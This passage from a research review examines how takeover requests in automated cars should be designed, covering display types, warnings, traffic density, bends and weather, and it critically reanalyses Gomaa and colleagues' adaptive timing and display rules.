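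Some designers have put the request on the device the driver is already using. When Melcher and colleagues showed it on the driver's smartphone in addition to the usual sound and instrument panel message, average response time fell from 3.78 to 3.44 seconds, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In another study that Kim and colleagues reviewed, this arrangement increased drivers' trust in the car but did not reliably speed up their responses.

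### Reasons, directions and reminders to look

Half of the students in Shi and colleagues' experiment saw a generic takeover request, either two hands on a red steering wheel or red lights all round. For the other half, the request also showed which way to go, with green on a side meaning the lane was free and red meaning it wasn't. Cars were approaching in the neighbouring lanes at 130 km/h. Drivers who were shown the direction took over after 2.46 seconds, compared with 2.75 for the others (p = 0.07, short of the usual threshold for significance), and their peak acceleration was lower, at 4.46 m/s² compared with 5.71 (p = 0.02).

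They also spent about half as much time looking in the mirrors, 6.5 percent of the 7 seconds compared with 12.4 percent. The display was always right in this experiment, so trusting it did no harm. On a real road, the car hands back control because it has reached a situation it can't handle, and it might be no better at detecting traffic in the next lane. If it missed a motorcycle there, a driver who steered towards the green light without checking could hit it.

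Some takeover requests prompt drivers to look around more but leave the decision to them. In an experiment by Telpaz and colleagues, the seat vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, and drivers changed lanes sooner and checked their mirrors more often. White and colleagues displayed a message during the takeover telling drivers to check for hazards. The message didn't change the takeover time, but drivers checked their mirrors for hazards.

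A takeover request can also explain why drivers have to take over, which should help them understand the scene more quickly. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the effects of age-friendly human-machine interfaces*, tested this with 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 and 37 aged 20 to 35. The team had interviewed older drivers about what they wanted from an automated car, and built two of the most common wishes into the interface. The drivers read aloud from a tablet while the simulated car drove itself for a minute, at 30 mph (48 km/h) on a city road or 60 mph (97 km/h) on a motorway. They then received a takeover request 20 seconds before the car would have reached a stationary vehicle.

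Each driver experienced four versions of the request. The first was a plain request with sound and a visual message. The second added the reason, a parked car ahead, straight after the request. In the third, the car announced about 10 seconds before the request that it was driving itself and at what speed. The fourth combined this status announcement with the reason.

| Version | Takeover time, older drivers (s) | Takeover time, younger drivers (s) | Peak acceleration, all (m/s²) | Hasty takeovers (of 76) |
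|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.46 | 3.09 | 2.72 | 3 |
| Reason | 3.61 | 3.89 | 3.36 | 13 |
| Status | 3.17 | 3.64 | 2.02 | 9 |
| Status and reason | 3.12 | 3.40 | 1.99 | 4 |

A takeover counted as hasty if the driver steered or pressed a pedal before their eyes, hands and feet were all back in the driving position. Li and colleagues conclude that status and reason together worked best. Among drivers, 98.7 percent said they would like that version in their car, compared with 51.3 percent for the plain request.

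Giving the reason on its own produced the most hasty takeovers, the roughest manoeuvres and the highest workload scores, even though 83 percent of drivers liked it. Almost everyone who heard it braked as well as steered, while with the plain request 67 of the 76 only steered round the parked car. Perhaps hearing about the car before seeing it alarmed people who had 20 seconds to spare.

Older drivers started sooner with all the richer versions than with the plain request, by 0.85 seconds with the reason alone and by about 1.3 seconds with either version that included the status. Younger drivers were fastest with the plain request. Starting later does no harm with such a long time budget, so the lower accelerations are a better argument for the status message than the takeover times.

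The status message may have helped because it gave drivers early notice of a request, like the "attention please" in Zhang and colleagues' two-stage warning. Every automated drive lasted one minute and the voice always came about 10 seconds before the end, so drivers could learn that a request would follow, and the words about speed and automation might not have mattered. Li and colleagues instead credit the information itself, suggesting that knowing the car's status keeps the driver more aware of the situation. Status messages at irregular times, some of them followed by no request, could separate the two explanations.

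### Graphics laid over the road

Augmented reality head-up displays draw graphics that seem to sit on the real scene, such as a box around a stopped car or a green strip along a free lane. They should take less attention away from the road, since a driver looking at the graphic is also looking at the thing it marks. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two recent driving studies in which boxes around hazards made drivers less likely to miss them. They also cite flight experiments in which a tunnel drawn along the flight path had the opposite effect, apparently because it was so compelling and matched no real object outside.

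In the four augmented reality takeover experiments that Kim and colleagues reviewed, the graphics did not change how soon drivers first steered or braked, but they improved what drivers did next. Lorenz and colleagues showed some drivers a red marking over the danger and others a green corridor along a safe path round it. A quarter of the red group braked without changing lanes, and none of that group checked the neighbouring lane when moving over. Everyone in the green group steered round the obstacle, following similar paths. Eriksson and colleagues found that a coloured carpet or arrows on the road led drivers to change lanes or brake earlier than they did with no graphics, while a sphere marking the slow vehicle ahead did not. Highlighting a hazard shows drivers the reason for the request, but they still have to work out how to respond.

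*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three kinds of head-up information found in Chinese cars. The simplest was a drawing of the lane lines and the driver's own car, another was a live model of all the surrounding traffic, and the third laid markings over the real road. Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second dashcam clips at three levels of complexity and clicked a mouse or pressed the space bar when they would take over. When the picture froze, they answered questions about the scene.

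Drivers with the augmented reality markings answered about 86 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the simple drawing and 46 percent for the live traffic model. (These are averages of the figures for men and women at each level of complexity.) Drivers with the markings responded 0.75 seconds after the hazard became visible, only slightly faster than those with the simple drawing (0.81 seconds) but much faster than those with the traffic model (1.28 seconds). In the least complex clip, they were slower than drivers with the simple drawing, at 0.90 seconds compared with 0.67. Only six people saw each combination of display and scene.

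The response times measure how quickly drivers spotted a hazard in a film, with no takeover request, steering or braking. A desktop monitor also puts the graphics and the road at the same distance, while a driver in a car may have to refocus between them. The live traffic model's poor result is still interesting because the model gave drivers the most information about other vehicles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that drivers found it hard to judge relative speeds from the model, and matching small drawn cars to real ones also takes time.

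Designers could also present the information in stages. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, divided a request into what (please take over), why (vehicle breakdown ahead) and how (change lanes to the right). One version showed all three parts at once. The other showed "what" immediately, "why" after 1.5 seconds and "how" after 3 seconds, within a 7-second time budget. The researchers also compared still and animated graphics.

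Twenty-one people watched videos of these requests. They first looked at the staged message after 0.60 seconds on average, half the time they took when everything appeared together, and they rated it easier to use. Animation brought no consistent benefit, and with it the staged message no longer drew the first look sooner. People also looked at the staged message fewer times (about 3 instead of 6.5), but the team notes that this may be partly because there was less to see.

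Participants in this experiment did not drive, so it could not reveal that the staged schedule shows the recommended lane too late. Shi and colleagues' drivers also had 7 seconds, and on average they first steered or braked after about 2.5 seconds, half a second before the lane would have appeared. Showing the manoeuvre before the reason might work better, and a driving experiment could test that order.

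### Harms and overload

Among results published between 2013 and 2020, Kim and colleagues counted 17 in which the new interface made drivers respond significantly faster, 3 in which it made them respond significantly more slowly, and 8 with no significant effect. (These add up to 28, although the review gives the total as 27.) In two of the three cases with slower responses, the designers had added text or an icon to a sound. In the third, they had added augmented reality to a vibration.

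The team thinks overload may be the cause, because drivers have to process whatever the interface presents. This fits the slower takeovers, but the review acknowledges that a short delay may make a takeover safer if the driver spends it understanding the situation. Shi and colleagues found no reliable difference in reported workload between any of the displays or between the generic and informative requests. A slower start combined with worse driving or higher workload would be better evidence for overload. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this for younger drivers, who started 0.8 seconds later and reported a higher workload with the reason alone than with the plain request.

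The count probably makes advanced interfaces look somewhat better than they are. When a study measured two kinds of response time, the team counted the result as positive if one improved significantly and the other improved at all. The count also gives small and large experiments the same weight. All 25 studies took place in simulators.

Response speed alone is a poor test of a takeover request. In Politis and colleagues' experiment, more urgent speech and vibration made drivers respond sooner, but they sometimes failed to take control and strayed further in their lane afterwards. Roche and Brandenburg found that an urgent request shortened takeover time when drivers had 7 seconds' warning but made no significant difference when they had 3, probably because they could already see how urgent the situation was. If so, an interface that makes its requests more urgent as time runs short would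 speed up takeover least when drivers have the least time.

### What an adaptive interface could vary

The evidence for always including a sound is stronger than for any other choice here. A car should not drop the sound even when its cameras indicate that the driver is watching the road, since an error could delay the takeover by several seconds and a needless beep does very little harm. Vibration is worth adding for drivers wearing headphones or talking on the phone. In an experiment by Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), which Li and colleagues summarise, 24 drivers reacted faster to sound and vibration together than to either alone.

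The main message should probably always appear in the same place. Gomaa and colleagues propose switching between head-up and head-down displays according to the situation, but the differences between locations in Shi and colleagues' data are at most a quarter of a second. A driver who looks in the wrong place could lose more time than that. Shi and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure the delay from an unexpected move, because drivers saw each display four times in a row after the experimenters had explained it. Repeating the message on the driver's phone avoids the problem because the usual message stays where it was.

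The content of the request is the best candidate for adaptation, because the amount a driver can use depends on the time available. With a few seconds left, a driver can use little more than a sound and a direction. Before a motorway exit, the car has time to give its status and then the reason for the request. Each colour and sound should keep the same meaning at every level of urgency, so that drivers don't have to learn several codes.

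If the car can't see the neighbouring lane well, it should leave out the direction and show the generic request with a reminder to check the mirrors. The driver must be able to tell this request apart from a signal that the lane is free. Drivers could choose more or less explanation in the settings, which would be safer than having the car infer their preference from their age. Older drivers in Li and colleagues' experiment started sooner on average with the extra information, but some individuals may not.

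Wang and colleagues' experiment did not test whether changing the form of the request each time works better than a good fixed default. Each driver got four requests, each with a different combination of signals, in an order they couldn't predict, which is close to what an adaptive interface would do. To measure any harm from that variation, the team would have needed a second group of drivers who got the same request all four times.

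## How traffic, speed and road layout change a takeover

An interface that adapts to its surroundings needs to tell easy takeovers from hard ones. Researchers usually call this difference environmental complexity, but they use the term for at least four things: the number of vehicles nearby, the speed, the shape of the road, and how cluttered or hidden the scene is. Gomaa and colleagues use opposite definitions in one paper. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 influences on how well drivers understand the scene when they take over, in four groups: the surroundings, the system, the driver and the non-driving task.

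During a takeover, nearby vehicles give the driver more to look at and may block an escape route. Higher speed leaves less time to respond. A sensor that recognises an obstacle at 200 metres gives the driver 9 seconds at 80 km/h but 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A bend makes the manoeuvre harder because the driver has to steer as soon as they take over. Clutter, darkness and fog make the hazard slower to find.

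Extra warning time helps a driver who has a lot to look at, but does much less for a driver with nowhere to steer, who mainly needs the car to slow down.

### Vehicles in the neighbouring lanes

The clearest figures on traffic come from a simulator study at the Technical University of Munich, where Körber, Gold and colleagues tested 72 people in two equal groups with average ages of 23 and 67. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Three times, about six minutes apart, a double beep sounded and a broken-down car appeared 233 metres ahead in the same lane, giving the driver 7 seconds to avoid it.

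The neighbouring lanes were either empty or had a vehicle every 100 or 50 metres (10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane). These vehicles drove at the same speed as the participant's car, which was always beside the middle of a gap, so a lane change was possible. Half the participants played Twenty Questions with the experimenter to simulate a phone call.

The team published the results in 2016 as two papers, one on traffic and one on age. Both papers describe the same drivers, though they are sometimes cited as separate findings. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times for each group in their review.

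| Drivers | Empty lanes (s) | 10 vehicles per km (s) | 20 vehicles per km (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no task | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Younger, Twenty Questions | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Older, no task | 2.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Older, Twenty Questions | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

Every group of drivers was slower with traffic, by 0.6 to 1.0 seconds at the first traffic level. Across all drivers, the average time was 2.57 seconds without traffic, 3.42 seconds at the first level and 3.51 seconds when traffic was doubled, with no significant difference between the two traffic levels on any measure. Traffic did not affect how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, so the delay came afterwards, presumably while they were looking around and deciding what to do.

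A later start was probably not a good sign, though the team considered whether it might be. The average minimum time to collision fell from 2.77 seconds with empty lanes to 1.72 and then 1.59 seconds, and crashes were more frequent with traffic. The team estimated the crash risk at above about 10 percent with 7 seconds' warning and ordinary motorway traffic. The averages exclude a 79-year-old driver who missed a takeover request entirely while the experimenter was answering a question in the game.

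The team calls the flattening a ceiling effect. Another explanation may be that the important difference is between an empty lane and an occupied one, since even a single vehicle forces the driver to check the mirror and judge a gap. The gaps were tight in both conditions with traffic. The next vehicle behind was about 50 metres back in one and 25 metres in the other, or 1.5 and 0.75 seconds at 120 km/h. The experiment didn't test densities between 0 and 10, so the data can't show where the jump occurs.

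A design rule that adds the same small amount of time for each extra vehicle would therefore fit badly. A straight line from the empty road to the densest one predicts 3.04 seconds at 10 vehicles per kilometre, almost 0.4 seconds too short.

Later modelling supports the importance of traffic. Gold, Happee and Bengler, in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), fitted regression models to takeover data and checked them on 729 takeovers from five other simulator experiments. Time budget, traffic density and repetition had strong effects on takeover performance, while the non-driving task, the lane and the driver's age explained little. However, one pooled estimate of the effect of traffic has the opposite sign.

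### What counts as "low" density

Some of the disagreement may come from density labels. Liang and colleagues' review calls the three Munich conditions low, medium and high, although the "low" one had no neighbouring vehicles. The review defines low density as up to 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane, so a road with 10 could be labelled low or medium.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that set traffic density by time headway, the number of seconds between one vehicle and the next. The neighbouring vehicles drove at 80 km/h with headways of 2.25 seconds (low density), 2.0 seconds (medium) and 1.75 seconds (high). At that speed, 2.25 seconds is 50 metres, so the "low" condition has about the same spacing as the "high" one in Munich.

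If most of the effect comes with the first few vehicles, an experiment whose lightest traffic has 50-metre spacing would show almost no effect of density, and a reader could wrongly conclude that traffic doesn't matter. The Delft experiment by Liang and colleagues avoided this by testing 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre, as in Munich.

### Traffic that leaves the way out open

In Munich, denser traffic gave drivers more to look at and also narrowed their way out. Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density*, separated these by putting all the other vehicles in the oncoming lanes. Eighty students each took over eight times on simulated urban and rural roads, with 0 or 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre, 4 or 7 seconds' warning, and an easier or harder memory task on a tablet. There was never another vehicle travelling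 in their direction, so the neighbouring lane was always free. (The speed limit on these roads was 35 mph, or 56 km/h, not the 130 km/h that the Delft review lists for a 2020 experiment by Du.)

Du and colleagues found that oncoming traffic did not change takeover time, which averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 seconds in every condition. It did reduce the minimum time to collision in the four events that required a lane change. With 7 seconds' warning, the average fell from about 3.3 to 2.7 seconds, and with 4 seconds' warning from about 1.4 to 1.3. The true reduction may be larger, because these averages leave out takeovers in which the driver hit something or left the road.

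Du and colleagues conclude that heavy traffic alone does not make drivers brake or steer more, but that a lack of escape paths does. Their data support the first claim. The second rests on a comparison with an experiment in Munich, where the drivers were older on average, the speed was twice as high and each person took over only three times. To settle the question, an experiment would need to separately vary the amount of traffic and whether the neighbouring lane is free.

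However, when oncoming traffic was heavy, students in the experiment who were doing the easier memory task looked at the road 0.84 to 1.00 seconds after the request, compared with 1.30 to 1.33 seconds for those doing the harder one. Without traffic, the choice of task made no reliable difference. Du and colleagues suspect that students with attention to spare were already watching the road because it was busy. If so, a busy road can prepare some drivers for a takeover before the request comes, and an empty one might make them less alert.

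### Bends

All the Munich requests came on straight roads. Borojeni, Boll and colleagues (2018), in *Feel the Movement*, studied requests on straight and curved roads, using a moving simulator so that people looking down at a task could feel the car's motion. People responded quickly to urgent requests on straight roads, as in earlier experiments, but on curves they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones.

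The obvious design rule, to sound a more urgent alarm when the situation is harder, would therefore have slowed drivers in one of the places where a delay is most dangerous. The reason isn't clear, but drivers who feel the car turning when they hear an alarm may be reluctant to grab the wheel before looking, in which case part of the delay is sensible caution. Most takeover simulators, including the ones used in Munich and by Du, don't move, so their drivers would not have felt the car turning.

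Naujoks, Mai and Neukum also used a moving simulator in *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*. The 16 participants read magazines while the car drove at 50 km/h in dense traffic. It issued takeover requests in three places: a straight stretch where the lane markings ended, the start of a work zone with temporary markings, and a bend with no obvious reason for the request. The request came only when the car had reached the system boundary, so the time budget was zero.

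On the bend, two drivers ended up in the neighbouring lane because they took over too late. The average differences between the bend, the work zone and the straight were not statistically significant (p between 0.25 and 0.44), though an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a real effect. Leaving out the sound worsened lane-keeping on the bend and in the work zone, but made no significant difference on the straight.

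Some geometry shows why a bend is less forgiving. Suppose the automation lets go and the car carries straight on while the road curves away. After *t* seconds at speed *v* on a bend of radius *r*, the car is off its line by approximately

drift = (*v* × *t*)² / (2 × *r*)

In a 3.75-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it goes straight on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it reaches the edge of the lane in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h. Very few of the drivers in these experiments would have begun to steer within 1.1 seconds. A longer time budget helps on a bend only if the automation keeps steering until the driver does. In the Munich experiment and in Du and colleagues' experiment, the automation switched off as the request sounded.

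### Hidden hazards and bad weather

Simulated hazards are usually easy to see. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that distinguishes overt hazards, which are in plain view, from covert ones, which the driver can't yet see or recognise as dangerous. Drivers tend to slow down earlier for overt hazards. With covert ones, they notice the danger late, arrive faster, brake harder and crash more often. The broken-down car in Munich, which appeared suddenly on a straight road, was overt once the driver looked up.

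The team's own experiment compared two visible hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stopped car blocking a lane. Thirty-eight drivers met each hazard three times, once with no other task, once during a conversation and once during a memory task. The type of hazard affected how people drove more than the tasks did. Manoeuvres took longer and varied more for the pedestrian than for the car.

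That result covers only the time from the driver's first control input until the hazard was cleared, not how quickly drivers responded to the request. Drivers could clear the hazard by stopping short of it or by crossing into the next lane. Stopping takes longer, and people probably tend to stop for a pedestrian and steer round a wreck, so the pedestrian may have changed the choice of manoeuvre without making the takeover harder. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too coarse to measure small differences in timing.

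Evidence on weather is weaker still. To sort their video clips by complexity, Zhou and colleagues had ten experienced drivers rate 24 features of a driving scene on a seven-point scale, then converted the ratings into weights that add up to 100. Weather and visibility together received 38, the road 32 and other traffic 30. Low visibility had the largest weight of any feature (11.3), and rain and large vehicles tied for second (8.7 each).

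This ranking comes from the entropy weight method, which gives the most weight to the features whose scores vary most, so it doesn't show which features are most dangerous. If all ten drivers had given fog the top score, fog would have received no weight. Low visibility may lead the list because the raters disagreed about it. The score also barely distinguishes between fast and slow traffic, which received 2.2 each. In the clips, poor visibility occurred with heavy traffic and sudden cut-ins, so the experiment can't isolate an effect of weather on takeovers.

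If rain cuts the available braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h rises from 64 to 96 metres. Fog and heavy rain can also shorten the range at which cameras recognise an obstacle, which reduces the time budget when the driver needs more time.

### What the car can measure

Experimenters know exactly how much traffic there is because they set it, but a car has to work out its surroundings from its sensors and map before it issues a takeover request. It often issues the request because those sensors have just encountered something they can't handle. Designers can't apply the rule "warn earlier in complex surroundings" until they define "complex" as a quantity the car can determine at that moment, accurately enough not to be misled.

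| Quantity | How well the car can know it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per kilometre | Roughly, from the few vehicles in sensor range | Speed, bends, whether there is a usable gap |
| Free neighbouring lane | Fairly well nearby, poorly for fast vehicles further back | Speed, bends, how much else the driver must look at |
| Own speed | Almost exactly, at all times | Everything outside the car |
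| Curvature | Well, from a map or the lane markings | Other vehicles and the obstacle itself |

Most experimenters report traffic density in vehicles per kilometre, which is one of the harder measures for a car to use. If vehicles in the next lane are 100 metres apart and the car can see 125 metres in each direction, it will count two or three of them and estimate the density at 8 or 12 per kilometre instead of 10. The Munich results suggest that a car does not need a more precise estimate, since takeovers were nearly the same at 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre.

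A rule based on traffic density alone fails on a fast, empty rural road. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a road with one lane in each direction might detect a fallen tree beyond a bend only 120 metres away. With no traffic, the rule classes this as the easiest kind of takeover, but the time budget is 4.3 seconds. A driver who needs 2.58 seconds to act, the average for younger people with no task and empty lanes in Munich, covers 72 metres before acting and another 64 metres braking at 6 m/s². The total is 136 metres, so this driver hits the tree or swerves.

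A rule based on a free neighbouring lane does little better here, because the only other lane carries oncoming traffic. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, an oncoming car could be 250 metres away, hidden by the bend, and arrive in 4.5 seconds.

The density rule also overestimates the difficulty of a takeover in a traffic jam. It would class the takeover as very hard because vehicles are packed together, but a car moving at 20 km/h can stop in less than 3 metres. On real roads, traffic generally slows as it gets denser, but simulators remove that link by holding the speed constant. The Munich team notes that traffic flow at 120 km/h becomes unstable above about 18 vehicles per kilometre, so its densest condition was near the limit a motorway can sustain at that speed.

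A system that considered only speed would have classed Naujoks and colleagues' bend, at 50 km/h, as easy. Curvature gives no information about an obstacle on a straight road, and is probably more useful for choosing when to make a request and how it should sound than for setting the time budget. If the boundary is far enough away, the car can wait until the road straightens before making the request. If it can't wait, Borojeni and colleagues' result is a reason not to make the request sound more urgent because of the bend.

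These failures are a reason to check several quantities separately instead of adding them into one complexity score, in which an empty road could offset a dangerous speed. If the time budget, which already accounts for speed, is too short for an unhurried takeover, the car should start braking when it makes the request, whatever the traffic. If the road bends, the automation should keep steering until the driver starts steering.

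The car needs to detect only whether the neighbouring lane is empty, and it can treat the lane as occupied when this is uncertain. In the Munich data, takeovers took about 0.9 seconds longer on average with an occupied lane than with an empty one, so wrongly assuming the lane is occupied adds little time. Slow drivers would need more extra time than this average, and the extra time doesn't open a gap in the traffic.

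## Two experiments turned into adaptive rules

Most takeover researchers finish with one recommended warning time or one preferred display. Gomaa and colleagues, a team based mainly at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, went further. They ran one experiment on displays and one on time budgets, then wrote rules for changing both as the situation changes:

- In complex surroundings, request a takeover 12 seconds ahead. In simple surroundings, 8 seconds is enough.
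- Use the head-up display when smooth driving matters most, as it does when there is no hazard.
- Use a head-down display when a fast response matters most, as it does with a hazard, especially in simple surroundings.
- Switch to the head-up display when the driver is watching the road.
- When choosing the time budget, ignore which non-driving task the driver is doing.

Gomaa and colleagues combine these into two examples in their abstract. A non-hazardous event in complex surroundings gets a long time budget and the head-up display, and a hazard in simple surroundings gets a shorter time budget and the head-down display. Neither example covers a hazard in complex surroundings, which is probably the hardest takeover.

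### The display experiment

Twenty-nine people drove two simulated routes of about seven minutes each, one from the countryside into a city and one in the opposite direction. The average speed limit was 70 km/h in the country and 30 km/h in the city. The car came upon obstacles such as crashes, a police operation and a broken-down car. Seven seconds before it would have hit each one, it prompted the driver to take over.

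The takeover request was an icon that appeared either straight ahead of the driver, on the simulated windscreen, or on a tablet fixed 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers searched for letters or typed city names on a separate tablet until they noticed the icon. They then pressed the red button on the steering wheel, drove past the obstacle and pressed the button again to hand control back to the car. The takeover times below are therefore times to the first button press.

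Each of the 29 drivers faced all eight combinations of two displays, two tasks and two kinds of road, which makes 232 takeovers, or 116 for each display. *Adaptive User Interface Approach for Efficient Transfer of Control* (Engel, 2023), a seminar presentation by the paper's second author, described the same eight combinations while the study was still being planned.

| Measure | Head-up | Head-down |
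|---|---|---|
| Missed requests (of 116) | 3 | 15 |
| Average time to button press, without misses (ms) | 2593 | 2779 |
| Average time to button press, counting each miss as 7 s (ms) | 2707 | 3325 |
| Match between the driver's path and an ideal path (1 = perfect) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Steering wheel activity (lower = calmer) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The averages in the third row follow from the two rows above it, and they differ by the 618 milliseconds that Gomaa and colleagues report. Without the misses, the gap is less than 0.2 seconds. The head-up display helped mainly by getting drivers to notice the request, and they also steered better afterwards. Overall workload scores did not differ, although drivers rated head-down takeovers as more rushed, more frustrating and more physically demanding. In a final questionnaire, 86 percent preferred the head-up display.

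Gomaa and colleagues mention no sound in this experiment, and a lack of sound could explain why drivers missed 18 requests. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, where every request included beeps, the head-up display saved no time, so the display's advantage might be much smaller in a car that also beeps.

### The head-down rule against the display data

The rule for hazards in simple surroundings assumes that drivers respond faster to the head-down display. Every takeover request in this experiment concerned a hazard, and the city counted as simple because of its low speeds, so half of the takeovers tested this case.

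Drivers missed 11 requests in the city and 7 in the country. Only 3 of the 18 misses involved the head-up display, so in the city drivers missed at least 8 of 58 requests on the head-down display and at most 3 of 58 on the head-up display. Gomaa and colleagues estimated that when drivers in the city did respond, they responded 752 milliseconds sooner to the head-up display (95 percent confidence interval 169 to 1335).

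They describe the 752 milliseconds as counting each miss as 7 seconds, but this doesn't fit their other figures. In the country, drivers were 420 milliseconds slower with the head-up display. Each driver used both displays equally often on both kinds of road, so the overall advantage should lie halfway between the two results:

(752 − 420) / 2 = 166 ms

This is close to the 186 milliseconds found when the misses are excluded and far from the 618 found when they are included, so the two regional figures probably leave the misses out. Counting them would increase the head-up advantage in the city and shrink the head-down advantage in the country, where at least 4 of the 7 misses were also on the head-down display.

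The 420-millisecond difference is the paper's best evidence that the head-down display is faster, but it comes from the surroundings where the example rule recommends the head-up display. The difference is also not statistically reliable, since its confidence interval runs from 1003 milliseconds in favour of the head-down display to 163 in favour of the head-up one. (The printed p-value of 0.04 doesn't agree with that interval.) The results give slightly more support for switching displays in the reverse of the way Gomaa and colleagues propose.

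The guidelines are also inconsistent about the default display. They begin by recommending the head-up display as "a baseline default" because it produced shorter reaction times and fewer misses. Later they suggest using the head-down display "as a default for faster reaction", which doesn't fit the data.

The experiment did not test the other half of the display rule, using the head-up display when there is no hazard, because every takeover involved a hazard. Drivers steered better with the head-up display, but they were avoiding obstacles, so this is a reason to use it for hazards too. Steering activity was also reliably calmer with it only in the city, where the surroundings were simple.

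The comparison between city and country is uncertain because the car stopped itself at a fixed point if the driver didn't respond. In the example that Gomaa and colleagues give, that point was 30 metres before the obstacle. At 30 km/h, the request appears 58 metres before the obstacle, so a driver would have 3.4 seconds to press the button before the car stopped. At 70 km/h, the driver would have about 5.5 seconds. If the distance was the same everywhere, some slow responses in the city were counted as misses and left out of the average. That could be part of the reason drivers there seemed to respond half a second sooner but missed more requests. The cut-off wouldn't affect the comparison between the displays, because it was the same for both.

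### The time-budget experiment

Thirty-seven people took part in the experiment on time budgets, and none of them had to avoid anything. The car drove at 70 km/h through city and countryside, and its takeover requests gave the driver 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it would stop driving itself. Each request combined a sound with a countdown on the simulated windscreen. After pressing a button to take over, the driver drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds and met a slow vehicle, such as a tractor, that they could choose to overtake. The automation then resumed.

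Each driver did this twelve times, once for every combination of three budgets, two kinds of surroundings and two tasks. One task was the letter search. In the other, drivers pressed a button when a red dot appeared on the centre screen, which kept their eyes roughly on the road.

Gomaa and colleagues left out hazards because they wanted to see how drivers use the time when nothing forces them to act. Their main measure of takeover quality was the time left on the countdown when the driver pressed the button. Subtracting the average time left from the time budget gives the average takeover time.

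| Time budget (s) | Time left at button press (s) | Implied takeover time (s) | Distance covered in the budget (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.73 | 78 |
| 8 | 4.61 | 3.39 | 156 |
| 12 | 8.27 | 3.73 | 233 |

The budget accounted for about 93 percent of the variance in time left in the relevant comparison, but this is mostly arithmetic. With budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, a driver who always took 3 seconds to press the button would have 1, 5 and 9 seconds left. The implied takeover time is more informative, and it rose by only one second as the budget rose by eight. Gold and colleagues' drivers used much more of their extra time, but they were facing a crash and had to choose what to do.

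The budget's only other reliable effect was on how rushed drivers felt. They rated the 4-second budget as more demanding than the 12-second one on the time-pressure scale of the NASA-TLX. Gomaa and colleagues report no reliable difference in ratings between the 8-second budget and either of the others.

Drivers also wore a headset that measured electrical activity in the brain, but the mental workload the team estimated from it did not differ by time budget, surroundings or task. Jungbluth, Rekrut and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Takeover Requests in Autonomous Driving to Mental Workload*, had already reported on what appears to be the same experiment. In their analysis of 40 people, workload rose after the takeover in 68 percent of cases with a 4-second budget, 66 percent with 8 seconds and 61 percent with 12. The trend is in the expected direction, but none of the differences between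 budgets was significant, and Jungbluth and colleagues concluded that the effect of timing "remains unclear". Gomaa and colleagues suspect the method, because turning a steering wheel disturbs the signal and other researchers had developed the method with people who sat nearly still.

### Why 12 seconds in one place and 8 in another?

A rule that gives drivers more time in complex surroundings would need evidence either that extra seconds help drivers more there than in simple surroundings, or that drivers respond more slowly there and so need a longer time budget to keep the same buffer.

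Gomaa and colleagues found no significant effect of the surroundings on time left (p = 0.08), and the surroundings did not significantly change the effect of the budget on time left (p = 0.43). With 37 drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and 0.08 is close enough to the usual threshold to justify another experiment. In the display experiment, drivers responded about half a second later in complex surroundings. Even if the same delay applied here, it would be a weak reason to give drivers four more seconds of warning.

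They interpret the missing interaction differently, and suggest that complexity should set the budget regardless of the task. But if a longer budget has the same effect in both kinds of surroundings, a single budget would serve both equally well. They also report that budget and surroundings did not interact in the workload ratings, but the test statistic they give, 45.71 with p < 0.001, would indicate a strong interaction. They give the same number elsewhere for the effect of the surroundings alone, so they probably copied it by mistake.

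Drivers rated the busy city as more demanding than the country, with higher scores for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort. This is a reasonable motive for giving them a longer warning in the city. It would have been evidence for the rule if the longer warning had improved the ratings or the driving more in the city than in the country.

They conclude that longer time budgets in complex surroundings led to better lane-keeping and fewer deviations, but they report no test of the budget's effect on lane-keeping. They did test speed and steering, and the budget made no significant difference to either (p = 0.77 and p = 0.22). These measures seem to cover the whole 40 to 60 seconds of manual driving, so they could easily miss poor driving in the first few seconds, when a short warning would cause problems.

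Preferring 8 seconds to 4 is sensible. Gomaa and colleagues justify recommending 8 seconds for simple surroundings by the larger lane deviations in the country, which they attribute to reduced vigilance. But the country lanes were up to 4 metres wide and the city lanes up to 3, and drivers had an empty road on which to overtake the tractor, so they may have deviated more because they had more room.

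Preferring 8 seconds to 12 is harder to defend. The concern is that drivers with too much time will become complacent, but nothing measured in the experiment got worse at 12 seconds. The practical drawback of a 12-second warning, in both the city and the country, is that the car needs to recognise the problem 233 metres ahead instead of 156.

### Joining the experiments

The combined rules depend on whether the surroundings are complex or simple, whether there is a hazard, and whether the time budget is long or short. Complexity means something different in each experiment. In the display experiment, the countryside counted as complex because cars went faster there. In the time experiment, the speed was the same everywhere, and the city counted as complex because it had more traffic and more to look at.

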